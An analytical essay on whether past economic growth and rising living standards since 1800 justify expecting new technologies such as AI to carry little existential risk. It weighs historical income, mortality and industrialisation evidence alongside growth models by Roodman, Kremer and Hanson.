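# Whether past economic growth trends predict existential risk from advanced technologies

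## What is the argument from past growth, and what would it have to show?

Since about 1800, people in most of the world have become much richer and longer-lived than their ancestors, in large part because of new technology. Some economists and philosophers infer that because earlier inventions made people better off, new ones, including artificial intelligence (AI), are unlikely to destroy humanity. Others reply that two good centuries cannot rule out a disaster that could happen only once, and some add that the same growth created the danger. A government that trusts the historical record has a reason to speed up research, while one that distrusts it has a reason to slow or steer research.

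The optimistic argument from past growth is that new technologies will be safe on balance because earlier ones raised living standards. The economist Michael Strain made this argument in a 2023 column for Project Syndicate. Technology leaders had just warned that certain AI systems posed profound risks to humanity, and nearly half the respondents in a YouGov poll had said they were concerned that AI might end the human race. Strain found this astonishingly pessimistic. In 1800, he wrote, 43% of children died before the age of five; by 1900 about a third died in their first years; by 2017 the global figure was 4%. He credited technological progress with the drugs, treatments and higher wages behind the fall, and with better food supplies and electric power. He concluded that generative AI (software that produces text, images and other content) would improve human welfare "like all general-purpose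 technologies before it". General-purpose technologies spread through most of the economy, and Strain's examples were electricity, electronics, modern transportation and the internet.

Strain also thought AI was more likely to prevent human extinction than to cause it. An AI-developed drug might stop a pandemic deadlier than COVID-19, he argued, and AI might help scientists understand volcanoes and find and remove threatening asteroids. He found these possibilities more plausible than AI turning nuclear weapons on their owners. He did expect painful disruption in labour markets, and favoured appropriate regulation.

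The argument is much older than AI. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) quotes the historian Thomas Macaulay, who asked in 1830 on what principle people with nothing but improvement behind them should expect nothing but deterioration ahead. Ord wrote his book to warn of human extinction, but he notes that 190 more years of progress followed and grants that pessimists seem to bear the burden of explaining why the trend should fail now. In *The AI Debate*, an essay for the Human Progress project's newsletter, Saul Zimet (2026) points to the poor record of past alarms, including twentieth-century forecasts that economic development would exhaust the world's resources before the century ended. The investor Marc Andreessen and the AI researcher Yann LeCun have defended their own versions of the argument.

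### The terms of the argument

Existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A war that left no survivors would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a collapse from which nobody could ever recover. A war that killed a billion people would be horrific, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild.

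Living standards include people's income, how long they live, how many of their children survive and how well they eat. Income is usually measured by real GDP per person, which is the value of everything a country produces in a year, adjusted for inflation and divided by its population. Two countries with the same real GDP per person can still have very different living standards if people in one of them die ten years earlier. For this reason, the economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow, whose work The Dispatch describes, built a welfare index for 134 countries that combines consumption with life expectancy, leisure and inequality.

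The hazard rate is the probability of existential catastrophe per year, given survival until then. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024), an economic model of the subject, defines cumulative risk, X, as the sum of the hazard rate over all future years. The chance of long-run survival is e^(−X), which is above zero only if X is finite. At a constant hazard rate of 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 90% chance of lasting a century, about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years, and no chance of surviving indefinitely. If the rate instead starts at 0.1% and halves every century, X is 0.2 and the chance of long-run survival is about 82%.

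Estimates of real hazard rates vary widely. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses two sets of figures for the annual risk of extinction from a genetically engineered pathogen once the necessary techniques exist in the late 2030s. The risk is 0.0002% in one set and 0.0228% in the other. At constant rates, the risk over a century would be about 1 in 5,000 or about 1 in 44.

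A reference class is the set of past cases from which someone takes a base rate for a new case. An insurer pricing a wooden house at the edge of a forest will get a different premium depending on whether it uses the fire rate for all houses in the country or for wooden houses near forests. The same choice arises with inventions. Strain compared AI with four civilian technologies, none of which has come close to ending civilisation. A comparison with nuclear weapons would start from a more worrying case.

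### The premises and the gap between them and the conclusion

With these terms the track-record argument can stand as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Over the past two centuries, new technology raised living standards.
2. Whatever made technology beneficial in that period still operates.
3. New technologies, including advanced AI (systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work), belong in the same reference class as the old ones.
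4. Therefore an existential catastrophe from new technology is unlikely.

Hardly anyone in the debate disputes that technology raised living standards; Ord accepts it and presents much the same evidence as Strain. There is more doubt about whether the cause of those gains still operates. In *Has Life Gotten Better?*, an essay on the quality of life since prehistory, Holden Karnofsky agrees that recent trends are good but thinks they mostly describe a few hundred years in which growing numbers of people moved from near-subsistence to having their basic needs comfortably met. He asks whether improvement is a deep pattern that follows from the growth of knowledge or a possibly unstable feature of an unusual period, and he does not think the evidence justifies confidence in the deep pattern. If most of the gain came from ending hunger and infectious disease, it is weaker evidence about inventions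 with other purposes.

The reference class is also open to dispute. "Technology" covers both vaccines and nerve gas, so a base rate for all technology averages over things that have little in common. A defender can answer that a broad class is the honest choice when nobody yet has advanced AI to examine, because a narrow class lets people pick the precedent that suits them. Cherry-picking is a fair concern, but the broad class still needs to be justified, and the same concern applies to a list of precedents that includes the internet and leaves out the hydrogen bomb.

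The three premises, if true, support the prediction that new technologies will probably keep raising living standards. But the conclusion is about the hazard rate, which neither child mortality nor income measures. A defender therefore has to add a premise, roughly that technologies which raise living standards also carry a very small chance of existential catastrophe. Strain partly supplies one in the part of his column that addresses extinction, where he discusses drugs, volcanoes and asteroids. These remarks rest on what AI might do in the future, however, so the fall in child mortality gives them little direct support.

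### Good on average and safe from ruin

The gap is easy to miss because people often conflate three claims. The first is that technology has been good on average. The second is that the next technology will be good on average across all the ways it might turn out. The third, which is much stronger, is that the next technology will not end the record of growth, or at least that the chance of its doing so is small enough to ignore.

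A hypothetical technology has a 90% chance of permanently doubling everyone's living standards and a 10% chance of killing everyone. If living standards today are 100 and extinction is 0, the average outcome is 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 0 = 180, which is 80% better than today. A prediction of large gains would probably be right, yet a 10% chance of extinction is too high to ignore by any ordinary standard. If several such technologies arrived one after another, each with the same odds, the cumulative chance of extinction would rise with each one.

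| Number of such technologies | Chance that humanity survives them all | Average living standards (today = 1) | Living standards if humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 5 | 59% | 19 | 32 |
| 10 | 35% | 357 | 1,024 |

If each new technology had a 10% chance of killing everyone and otherwise doubled incomes, average income, counting extinction as zero, would rise with each one even as extinction became the more likely outcome. A society that had survived five of these technologies would have seen incomes double every time, but the sixth would still carry a 10% chance of killing everyone. Counting extinction as zero also favours the technology, because it gives no extra weight to the future generations who would never live. The 10% is chosen to keep the arithmetic simple and is not an estimate for AI or anything else. The example shows only that a person can consistently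 expect the next technology to be the best ever made and also think its risks far too high.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), makes the same separation by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom calls the cumulative effect of the balls so far "overwhelmingly positive" and notes that nobody has yet drawn a black one, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy. He treats it as an open question whether the urn contains a black ball, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it does not.

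Bostrom's main illustration goes back to 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough. Any student could then have destroyed a city, and no government could have confiscated all the glass and metal in the world. Szilard would have needed physics to learn how hard a bomb would be to build, because the figures on income and mortality from 1800 to 1933 would have been the same in both cases.

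The physicist David Deutsch, whom Zimet quotes in reply, rejects the picture of a fixed urn. He argues that every white ball drawn also "reduces the number of black balls in the jar", because knowledge is what protects people from danger. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, no species could deflect it, and about three quarters of them died out. Humans have begun to develop ways to deflect asteroids. Deutsch's reply deserves weight because it offers a mechanism, which the track-record argument lacks. If protective discoveries reliably outpace dangerous ones, the hazard rate falls as technology advances, and the missing premise is true.

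Deutsch's examples show only that some discoveries lower the hazard rate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow technology to raise or lower it. A given level of technology may include both a widespread ability to engineer pathogens and better ways to detect diseases and make vaccines, and the hazard rate depends on the balance. Timing matters too, since a vaccine protects people only if it is ready before the pathogen spreads. Zimet concedes that new knowledge will always carry some chance of mass destruction, but argues that the risk is worth taking because a humanity that stopped learning would sooner or later fall to some natural threat. Quillette's *Creators and Destroyers of Worlds* (2026) goes further, claiming that progress inevitably brings developments with huge benefits and high extinction risks, which people must accept for the sake of abundance. Both essays defend technological progress,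 but neither supports Strain's conclusion that catastrophe is improbable, because a risk can be worth taking even at quite poor odds if refusing it is worse.

### The opposite inference

Other writers conclude from the same two centuries that growth has made the world more dangerous. Ord argues that agriculture, science and industry each gave people more power both to improve their lives and to do harm, and that the threat from human action overtook the threat from nature with the first atomic bomb. He thinks wisdom has not kept pace. In slides for a January 2025 talk on *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) attribute the following argument to Ord, the philosopher Derek Parfit and the astronomer Carl Sagan. Technological progress has raised the risk of existential catastrophe, especially through nuclear weapons, biotechnology, climate change and AI. Humanity is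 therefore in a time of perils, a period of high risk that will give way to very low risk if people get through it. Faster progress now could raise the risk further, so anyone who cares about the distant future should want to slow progress.

This inference also extrapolates from a trend. Nobody has ever observed an existential catastrophe, so the claim that the hazard rate has risen rests on reasoning about particular weapons and on episodes such as the Cuban missile crisis. These are evidence, since no society before 1945 could have fought a nuclear war, but a new capacity to cause a disaster does not establish how probable the disaster is. The selection of cases is a problem here too, because a list of bombs and engineered viruses leaves out technologies that reduce risk, such as vaccines.

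The time of perils hypothesis raises a further difficulty because it requires a rising risk to start falling. If risk has grown with technology until now, the past gives no direct reason to expect it to fall later. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that this hope may look naive, and they cite the philosopher David Thorstad, who has complained that writers mostly assert the hypothesis without defending it strongly.

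Slower growth would not necessarily be safer, even if the hazard rate is rising. A world that stopped developing today would keep its nuclear arsenals and its current hazard rate, and any constant rate above zero makes a catastrophe certain in the long run. In the December 2025 revision of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may well be high, since growth can bring forward technical solutions and make societies more willing to pay for safety. Their result applies to a world where some risky technology already exists. If stopping growth eliminated all risk, people would have to choose between higher consumption and a better chance of survival.

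## What happened to living standards under earlier technological change?

Most long-run income figures come from the Maddison Project, in which economic historians continue the work of the economist Angus Maddison. Its latest release, Bolt and van Zanden's *Maddison Project Database 2023* (2024), covers 169 countries up to 2022. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024) reports that average world income, measured as real GDP per person, rose by 1,271% between 1820 and 2020, to nearly fourteen times its 1820 level.

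The rise began much later in some regions than in others. Bolt and van Zanden gave regional averages in an OECD chapter, using an earlier version of the database. Their figures are in 2011 US dollars, adjusted for differences in living costs.

| Region | 1820 | 1900 | 1950 | 2016 | 2016 as a multiple of 1820 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 1,174 | 2,212 | 3,351 | 14,700 | 12.5 |
| Western Europe | 2,307 | 4,724 | 7,263 | 38,511 | 16.7 |
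| East Asia | 1,089 | 1,086 | 1,122 | 15,698 | 14.4 |
| South and Southeast Asia | 929 | 994 | 1,070 | 6,991 | 7.5 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 800 | 850 | 1,323 | 3,491 | 4.4 |

Average income in East Asia was almost the same in 1950 as in 1820, and in South and Southeast Asia it had risen by only 15%. More than half of the world's people lived in those two regions. Their record of fast growth covers about 75 years rather than 200.

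Life expectancy also rose late, mostly after 1900. Demographers usually measure it as how long a newborn would live if the death rates of its birth year never changed. By that measure, the world average was around 29 years in 1810, according to the estimate Karnofsky uses in *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?*. Our World in Data's *Life expectancy* series puts it at 32 in 1900 and 73 in 2023. Despite severe setbacks, such as the famine of China's Great Leap Forward and the HIV/AIDS epidemic in sub-Saharan Africa, the world average in 2019 was higher than any single country's average in 1950, according to Our World in Data.

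Much of the gain came from a fall in child mortality. Our World in Data's *Mortality in the past* (2019) compiles estimates by historians and archaeologists for many past societies. Almost everywhere, about half of all children died before the age of 15. The share was 40% in Sweden between 1750 and 1780, about half in Bavaria in the same period, and almost half in southern Peru two thousand years ago. By 1950 it had fallen to one in four worldwide, and it is now about 4%. Niger has the highest rate, at 15%, while several countries have reached 0.3%.

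Estimates also show a steep fall in extreme poverty. An infographic that Bill Gates shared in January 2019, based on work by Max Roser of Our World in Data, put the share of people in extreme poverty at 94% in 1820 and 10% in 2015. The economic historian Michail Moatsos later priced a basket of basic needs in each country and estimated that about three quarters of people could not afford it in 1820, compared with about a tenth in 2018.

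### How far to trust the early figures

No government measured GDP in 1820, so historians reconstruct it. In the notes to Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* series, Bolt and van Zanden warn that no official statistics fully cover the components of GDP before 1900. For pre-industrial economies, researchers mostly estimate GDP indirectly. They use records of wages and prices to work out how much food people could have bought, and infer farm output from that. The share of people living in towns then helps them estimate the rest of the economy. Only a few tax surveys allow a more direct calculation, such as those of England in 1086, Tuscany in 1427 and Holland in 1514.

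Maddison's dataset has grown from 158 observations for the years before 1820 in its original version to close to 2,800 in the 2023 release, but most of the world is still missing. According to *Augmenting the availability of historical GDP per capita estimates through machine learning*, a paper that tries to fill the gaps, the database covers only 11 European countries for 1750 and only five for the 1300s.

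Bolt and van Zanden grade their regional estimates from 1, for official statistics, to 4, for guesses from proxy information. For 1820, no region's estimate is graded better than 3, and five of the eight are graded 4. Comparing incomes across countries is also difficult because a dollar buys different amounts in different countries, and these differences change over time. When Bolt and van Zanden projected incomes backwards using 2011 price levels, Iraq came out as the richest country in 1820, which they call implausible. Incomes calculated with 1990 price levels matched independent comparisons better, so they kept those price levels for the older periods.

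Charts that start in the year 1 warrant particular caution. Our World in Data's *Global average GDP per capita over the long run* (2025) joins three datasets: World Bank figures from 1990 onward, Maddison Project growth rates that extend the line back to 1820, and an older database, which Maddison finished in 2010, for earlier years.

These weaknesses matter much more for some claims than for others. Even if world income in 1820 was double the estimate, it has still risen nearly sevenfold since. But an error that large would hide any change of 20% or so between two medieval centuries.

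The evidence on child mortality is firmer, though it has its own gaps. Small bones decay quickly, and many societies kept no record of babies who died soon after birth. Our World in Data's *Child mortality rate* series leaves out historical entries that their compilers had labelled "Guesstimate". A simple calculation still supports the high figures. If couples had four children and all survived to become parents, the population would double every generation. Couples in the past usually had more than four, yet world population grew by only about 0.04% a year between 10,000 BCE and 1700, so a large share of children must have died before having children of their own.

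### The dispute over poverty

The anthropologist Jason Hickel attacked the Gates infographic and the wider outlook behind it, which he called "new optimism". The researcher Max Daniel, who collected the exchange in *What's the right narrative about global poverty and progress?*, distinguishes two objections. Hickel argued that poverty figures going back to 1820 are "meaningless" because nobody gathered real data until 1981, and that the optimists had chosen the wrong indicators.

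Hickel argued that the data leave out resources that had no price. Many people in 1820 lived from common land, forests and their own livestock, and colonial governments and landowners later drove many of them into wage work. Their money income could rise while they lost these resources. Roser and his colleague Joe Hasell replied that the historical estimates do try to count food that families grew for themselves. This answers the claim that the figures cover only cash, but it does not account for the loss of land or independence.

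The income figures give a rough check on the optimists' side. World income per person in 1820 was about $3.20 a day, and the World Bank's line for extreme poverty was $1.90 at the same prices. GDP includes spending by governments and investors, so households had less than this average to live on. Because incomes were also unequal, a very large share of people must have lived near or below the line. The check is only partly independent, since it uses the same reconstructed GDP.

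Hickel preferred a poverty line of $7.40 a day. More people lived below that line in the 2010s than in 1981 because the world's population had grown, but they made up a smaller share of it. The disagreement is about whether the number or the share of people in poverty matters.

Daniel doubts that better data would overturn the optimists' main conclusion. He is less certain about what makes people's lives go well. One of his examples is the Easterlin paradox, the finding that richer people within a country report being happier, but the country's average happiness often doesn't rise as it grows richer. None of this changes the child mortality figures, which don't depend on price comparisons or a poverty line. Hickel's objections are therefore most damaging to claims about who gained, when, and at whose expense.

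### Karnofsky's longer record

Most evidence for progress covers only the last few centuries. Karnofsky reviewed the 73 charts that Steven Pinker uses in *Enlightenment Now* to show that life has improved, and found that six began before 1700 and one before 1300.

Karnofsky listed sixteen things that matter to people, from hunger and violence to friendship and meaning, and looked for systematically collected data on them. He set aside diaries and historians' descriptions because readers can interpret them to fit their expectations. He found large, steady improvements in poverty, hunger, health and education over the past two centuries. Homicide also fell, though large wars and atrocities make the overall trend in violence less clear. Mental health appeared mostly unchanged, deaths from drug and alcohol disorders had risen since 1990, and he found no good long-run data on job satisfaction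 or people's sense of meaning. He concluded that human life is better now than it has ever been.

Living standards followed a very different pattern before 1800. Karnofsky guesses that farming made life worse for the average person. He calls the thousands of years between early farming and about 1300 the "mystery period", because written statistics did not yet exist and few researchers draw conclusions from skeletons. Child mortality looks flat from about 400 BCE, as do European heights from about the year 0. After 1300, some things improved in parts of Europe, where homicide fell, literacy spread and governments eventually banned torture.

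Incomes and technical skill grew at times during these millennia. Romans of the first centuries CE had bigger houses, better plumbing and far more manufactured goods than their ancestors, but there is little sign that they were healthier. Karnofsky therefore distinguishes people "getting richer and more powerful" from their lives improving. He thinks the last few centuries clearly show both, while the earlier period may show only growing wealth and power.

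In *Summary of history (empowerment and well-being lens)*, Karnofsky uses "empowerment" to mean growth in people's options and capabilities, which has continued through most of recorded history. As far as anyone can tell, health and nutrition did not improve along with it for thousands of years, as they should have if empowerment reliably made life better. Empowerment, health and nutrition have clearly risen together for only about 200 years. This short overlap is the main reason he doubts that improvement is a deep pattern.

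Before 1800, better farming mostly led to more people rather than richer people, because families grew until the extra food ran out. Modern science, public health and falling birth rates broke that link. Optimists can therefore reasonably argue that population growth, not technology, explains the long stagnation in living standards, and that the centuries before 1800 may be a poor guide to the effects of technology today. But this means they can't use the earlier record to support their forecast, which then depends on conditions that began around 1800 and might not last.

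Karnofsky acknowledges that he could easily change his mind. Some archaeologists estimate that prehistoric people lived only about 20 years on average. If he trusted those estimates, he might conclude that health had been improving slowly all along, and he would then expect further technology to keep helping. Good evidence that hunter-gatherers were very happy would push him the other way. He based his chart of quality of life over time mostly on the logarithm of world income, with a bonus for the era before farming that he admits was somewhat arbitrary, so the chart is not independent evidence.

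The chart leaves out animals because Karnofsky finds the combined effect on humans and animals too hard to judge. He regards factory farming, which he dates from the 1930s, as the clearest case of the world getting worse with industrialisation. A reader who gives animals much weight could accept every figure above and still deny that the last century was an improvement.

### The move to farming

People began to live from crops and herds around 10,000 BCE, in what archaeologists call the Neolithic Revolution. Most of the evidence about how this change affected their health comes from skeletons. Leg bone length gives a person's height, which depends partly on food and illness in childhood. Grooves in tooth enamel mark times when a child stopped growing. Porous patches in the skull can indicate anaemia, and other bone damage points to infection.

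At Dickson Mounds in Illinois, archaeologists compared people who lived before and after their community turned to intensive maize farming around 1150 CE. Enamel defects became about 50% more common, signs of anaemia increased fourfold and signs of infection threefold. Disease spread in crowded permanent villages, and a diet based on one crop lacked nutrients that foragers had got from more varied food.

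Height is harder to interpret, because farmers often migrated into new regions and brought different genes with them. To account for this, Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues used DNA to predict each person's height in a 2022 study of 167 ancient Europeans. Relative to that prediction, early farmers were about 3.8 centimetres shorter than earlier foragers. Heights recovered gradually over the Copper, Bronze and Iron Ages.

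Some anthropologists have warned that bone lesions can be a misleading measure of health. Lesions take time to form, so a skeleton that has them belonged to someone who survived for a while, and a person who died quickly may leave a skeleton that looks healthy. More lesions among farmers could therefore partly mean that more sick people lived long enough to develop them. This objection applies less to the height results.

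Child mortality does not seem to have changed much with the shift to farming. In the studies behind Our World in Data's figures, 49% of children in hunter-gatherer societies died before puberty, and about half did in later farming societies. However, most of those hunter-gatherers lived in recent times and may differ from the foragers of 10,000 BCE. Karnofsky judges the shift negative mainly for other reasons. Settled societies had more hierarchy and slavery, and he estimates that their rates of violent death were perhaps double those of nomadic foragers. Early farmers were probably shorter, sicker and less free, but the evidence that they died younger is weak.

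### Britain during the Industrial Revolution

Industrial Britain left far better records. In a 2009 paper, the economic historian Robert Allen used them to compare output per worker with real wages, meaning wages adjusted for the cost of living.

| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

For sixty years, British workers' output rose much faster than their wages, which grew only slightly. Allen named this period "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who published *The Condition of the Working Class in England* in 1845, around the time the pause was ending. In Allen's explanation, new machines raised the demand for capital, which was scarce, so profits grew as a share of national income. Owners reinvested much of the profit. Once the country had built enough machines, railways and factories to make full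 use of the new technology, wages began to catch up.

Average income would not have revealed the pause. In Bolt and van Zanden's figures, British GDP per person rose by 22% between 1820 and 1840 alone.

Historians have argued since Engels's time about how much British workers' living standards improved during the Industrial Revolution. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson calculated in 1983 that workers' real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Charles Feinstein found in 1998 that the living standard of the average working-class family improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. They disagreed largely over how far prices had fallen after the Napoleonic Wars, and Feinstein also accounted for unemployment and the number of children each worker had to support. Gregory Clark later estimated larger gains than Feinstein had. Historians on both sides agree that wages rose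 strongly in the second half of the nineteenth century.

Health in the cities got worse. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated that life expectancy in the largest provincial cities fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to about 29 in the 1830s, when the average for England and Wales was around 41. Cities had grown much faster than their drains and water supplies. Army recruits born in the middle of the century were shorter than those born a generation before, and some historians think the decline began in the late eighteenth century. But recruits can get shorter even when the population does not, because tall, healthy men may find better jobs than soldiering when civilian wages rise.

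Even if wages stagnated, industrialization may not have been the cause. Britain was at war with France for most of the period from 1793 to 1815, and England's population roughly doubled between 1780 and 1840, both of which could have held wages down. T. S. Ashton, an optimist in this debate, argued in the 1940s that living standards should be compared with what so many people would have faced without factories, and pointed to the famine in Ireland. His argument is a serious one about wages, but it is less convincing about deaths in industrial cities, where crowding and filthy water came with the factories.

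### Did large transitions harm most of the people in them?

In his 2026 essay *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, David Manheim accepts that technology has brought great benefits in the long run, but argues that the largest transformations hurt most of the people who lived through them. He estimates that the harm lasted about 10,000 years for agriculture and about 100 years for industry.

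The evidence above supports a weaker version of his two main examples. He writes that agriculture greatly worsened lifespans as well as health, but the child mortality estimates give little evidence that lifespans got much worse. He also writes that over a third of the British population worked in a factory in 1840. About two fifths of the labour force then worked in manufacturing, mining and building, many of them at home or in small workshops, and the labour force was well under half of the population. The harm in the industrial cities was real, but it affected a smaller share of the population than his figure implies.

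To test the idea more widely, Manheim asked ChatGPT to name the five largest technological transformations. It added writing, metalworking (especially iron), and the combination of electricity, computing and telecommunications. He then asked whether there was a plausible case that each had been bad for most of the people immediately affected. ChatGPT gave one for each, for example that early writing mainly helped palaces and temples to tax people and control their labour. Manheim concedes that the question was leading, and that his first, more neutral wording had produced a list of benefits. The exercise shows that someone can make a case against each technology, but it does not weigh the harms against the benefits.

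Manheim names vaccines, sanitation and infection control as exceptions, which helped people at once and continued to help them. He thinks refrigerators, washing machines and bicycles probably did too. He suggests that inventions that directly meet a need tend to be good from the start, while those that change production or help some groups organise tend to strengthen the powerful first and harm others along the way. The distinction is plausible, but he drew it after looking at these cases, so they cannot be used to confirm it.

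One of Manheim's readers objected that electrification reached people fairly smoothly, was useful as soon as they were connected, and did little harm to those who had to wait. Manheim granted that electrification was arguable but called it a much smaller revolution when separated from information technology, and the reader disagreed. The reader also doubted that the harms of early industry were new, since deaths had outnumbered births in large cities since Roman times and child labour had long been normal. Manheim answered that pollution data from places that industrialised early show very large harms. Coal smoke was the immediate problem, and the warming effect of burning coal became apparent much later.

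In another exchange, a reader suggested that farming had allowed more children to live, and that a larger population meant more friends, family and security. Manheim replied that rulers taxed away the surplus and that farmers were tied to their land, and the reader conceded that farming had been bad for the individual. Someone else asked about total instead of average well-being, because far more people were alive, and possibly living well, in 1000 CE than in 10,000 BCE. Anyone who counts extra lives as a benefit could therefore judge the transition to farming a success.

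One reader also argued that when sanitation reached poor countries before modern farming did, populations outgrew their food supply and people stayed poor. Manheim doubted this without evidence. Others wondered whether modern institutions would handle disruption better, as Norway did with its oil wealth. Manheim agreed that institutions matter and credited regulation with stopping the worst abuses of early industry.

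Manheim recognises that a handful of very different transitions is a weak basis for prediction. He gives odds of only two to one that, if superhuman AI has led to a good future by 2040, people will broadly agree that the transition included a clearly harmful period. His argument is tentative as a forecast for AI but stronger as a correction to the track-record argument, because during Engels' pause output grew for two generations while most workers gained little.

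### Hardship and extinction

Neither the shift to farming nor industrialization brought humanity close to extinction. According to estimates Karnofsky cites, world population grew from roughly 4 million in 10,000 BCE to about 10 million by 7000 BCE, even as farmers became shorter and sicker. Britain's population grew quickly throughout the decades when conditions in its industrial cities were worst. A larger and more widespread population is harder to wipe out, so these periods may have made the species safer even though they were miserable to live through. Manheim's examples are therefore evidence against expecting new technology to make people better off quickly, but they do little to show that the hazard rate is high.

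The harm ended as people saw the damage, found its cause and slowly fixed it. The physician John Snow traced a cholera outbreak in London to a water pump in 1854. Engineers built the city's great sewers over the next two decades, and Parliament passed a major Public Health Act in 1875. Much of the long-run improvement in living standards depended on survivors making corrections like these, which nobody could do after an existential catastrophe.

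Hard transitions can also lead to wars, and Manheim worries that even a brief upheaval could now include nuclear war or engineered plagues. No Neolithic village or Victorian government could have caused either, so humanity's survival of those earlier upheavals is weak evidence that it would survive another of the same severity.

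## Which growth trend would one extrapolate?

Extrapolating past growth requires deciding how far back to look. David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, finds that US income per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, and describes that growth as remarkably steady. The rate is close to the 2% that many writers use for the richest economies.

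Over a longer period, growth sped up. In *Hyperbolic growth*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano lists how long the world economy took to double each time. The first doubling after the year 1 took about 1,000 years and the next about 600. The doubling that ended in 1860 took a century, and the one that ended in 1975 took only 15 years. Growth then slowed, with the next doubling taking 20 years and the one after that even longer. According to AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, growth over the last half-century has been far behind the long-run trend.

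The forecast depends heavily on which period one extrapolates. At 2% growth a year, the world economy would be about five times its 2019 size by 2100. If growth fell to 1%, the economy would slightly more than double. If the acceleration of the last ten thousand years resumed, output would pass five times its 2019 level long before 2100.

### Steady growth

The usual forecast is that the economy will grow exponentially, by the same percentage every year. Roodman sets out the case for this forecast before challenging it. Population growth is slowing, and countries such as China will grow more slowly as they catch up with the richest countries, as Japan did. Total world growth should therefore settle at 2.5% a year or less.

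Two centuries of steady growth in a leading economy deserve weight, especially because they include two world wars and the Great Depression. But economists have no convincing explanation for why growth was so steady. In the model that Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, growth is steady because Solow assumed that technology improves at a fixed rate that nothing in the economy affects.

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, drops that assumption. In his example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest and can triple every input, which raises output ninefold, to 36. Growth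 speeds up because a richer society can afford more research, and everyone can use a new idea at the same time.

Charles Jones has suggested that population growth kept the modern growth rate steady. Roodman finds this sensible, but notes that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s without a matching fall in the growth of income per person. He thinks it is hard to rule out that steady growth is a temporary departure from a longer pattern of acceleration, or a stage on the way to slower growth.

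### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer gives an influential explanation of the acceleration in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, so twice as many people produce twice as many inventions. He adds that in pre-industrial economies, better technology led to more people rather than higher incomes, and the larger population then improved technology faster.

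In Kremer's equations, technology grows at the rate g × p, where p is population and g is research productivity per person. If land accounts for a third of output, a 1% improvement in technology feeds 3% more people. Population then grows at the rate 3 × g × p, so its growth rate is proportional to its size.

Kremer's data fit this pattern well until about 1960. In 10,000 BCE, when there were 4 million people, population grew by about 0.0045% a year. It grew by 0.06% in the year 1, when there were 170 million people, and by 1.8% in 1950, when there were 2.5 billion. Across the whole series, each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point of extra annual growth.

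Kremer also found a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BCE, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from one another. If population drives invention, the largest regions should have advanced furthest by the time Europeans reconnected them. In 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania. The people of Flinders Island had died out. He calculates that the four inhabited regions had a 1 in 24 chance of falling into that order at random. But four regions are a small sample, and larger regions also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could also explain their lead.

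If the growth rate keeps rising with population, as the equation implies, population becomes infinite at a definite date, which is impossible. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve and gave the date, apparently as a joke, as Friday 13 November 2026. World population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020. Kremer attributes the slowdown to rising incomes, which eventually led people to have fewer children. His theory had fitted a million years of data but needed amending within a decade of its best fit. A commenter on *Modeling the Human Trajectory* said that models of early growth naturally break down in this way.

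### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson explains the acceleration differently. He divides history into a few long periods of steady growth, or modes, each of which ended when a much faster one took over. His preferred version has three modes.

| Mode | Doubling time of the world economy | When it began to dominate | Growth due to the mode |
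|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | about 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE | about 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | over 590-fold |

The date for industry looks odd because Hanson's formula allows one mode to replace another slowly. Farming displaced hunting quickly because the two competed for land and workers. But industry and farming complemented each other, and he estimates that the change from farming to industry was only half complete in 2020.

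Hanson then asks what would happen if there were another such change. Farming doubled the economy about 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry doubles it about 144 times as fast as farming. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by those numbers gives a new doubling time of between 1 and 2.5 weeks. He admits it is hard to see how an economy could grow so fast, but points out that a forecast of industrial growth would have seemed just as fantastic to farmers.

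His forecast depends heavily on the choice of formula. A simple sum of four exponential curves fits the past almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. That sum gives a next doubling time of between about 18 days and four years. The date when the next growth mode would begin is even less certain. If each mode multiplied the economy by a similar amount, the next one should have begun in 1976 or 1996. Another way of counting gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

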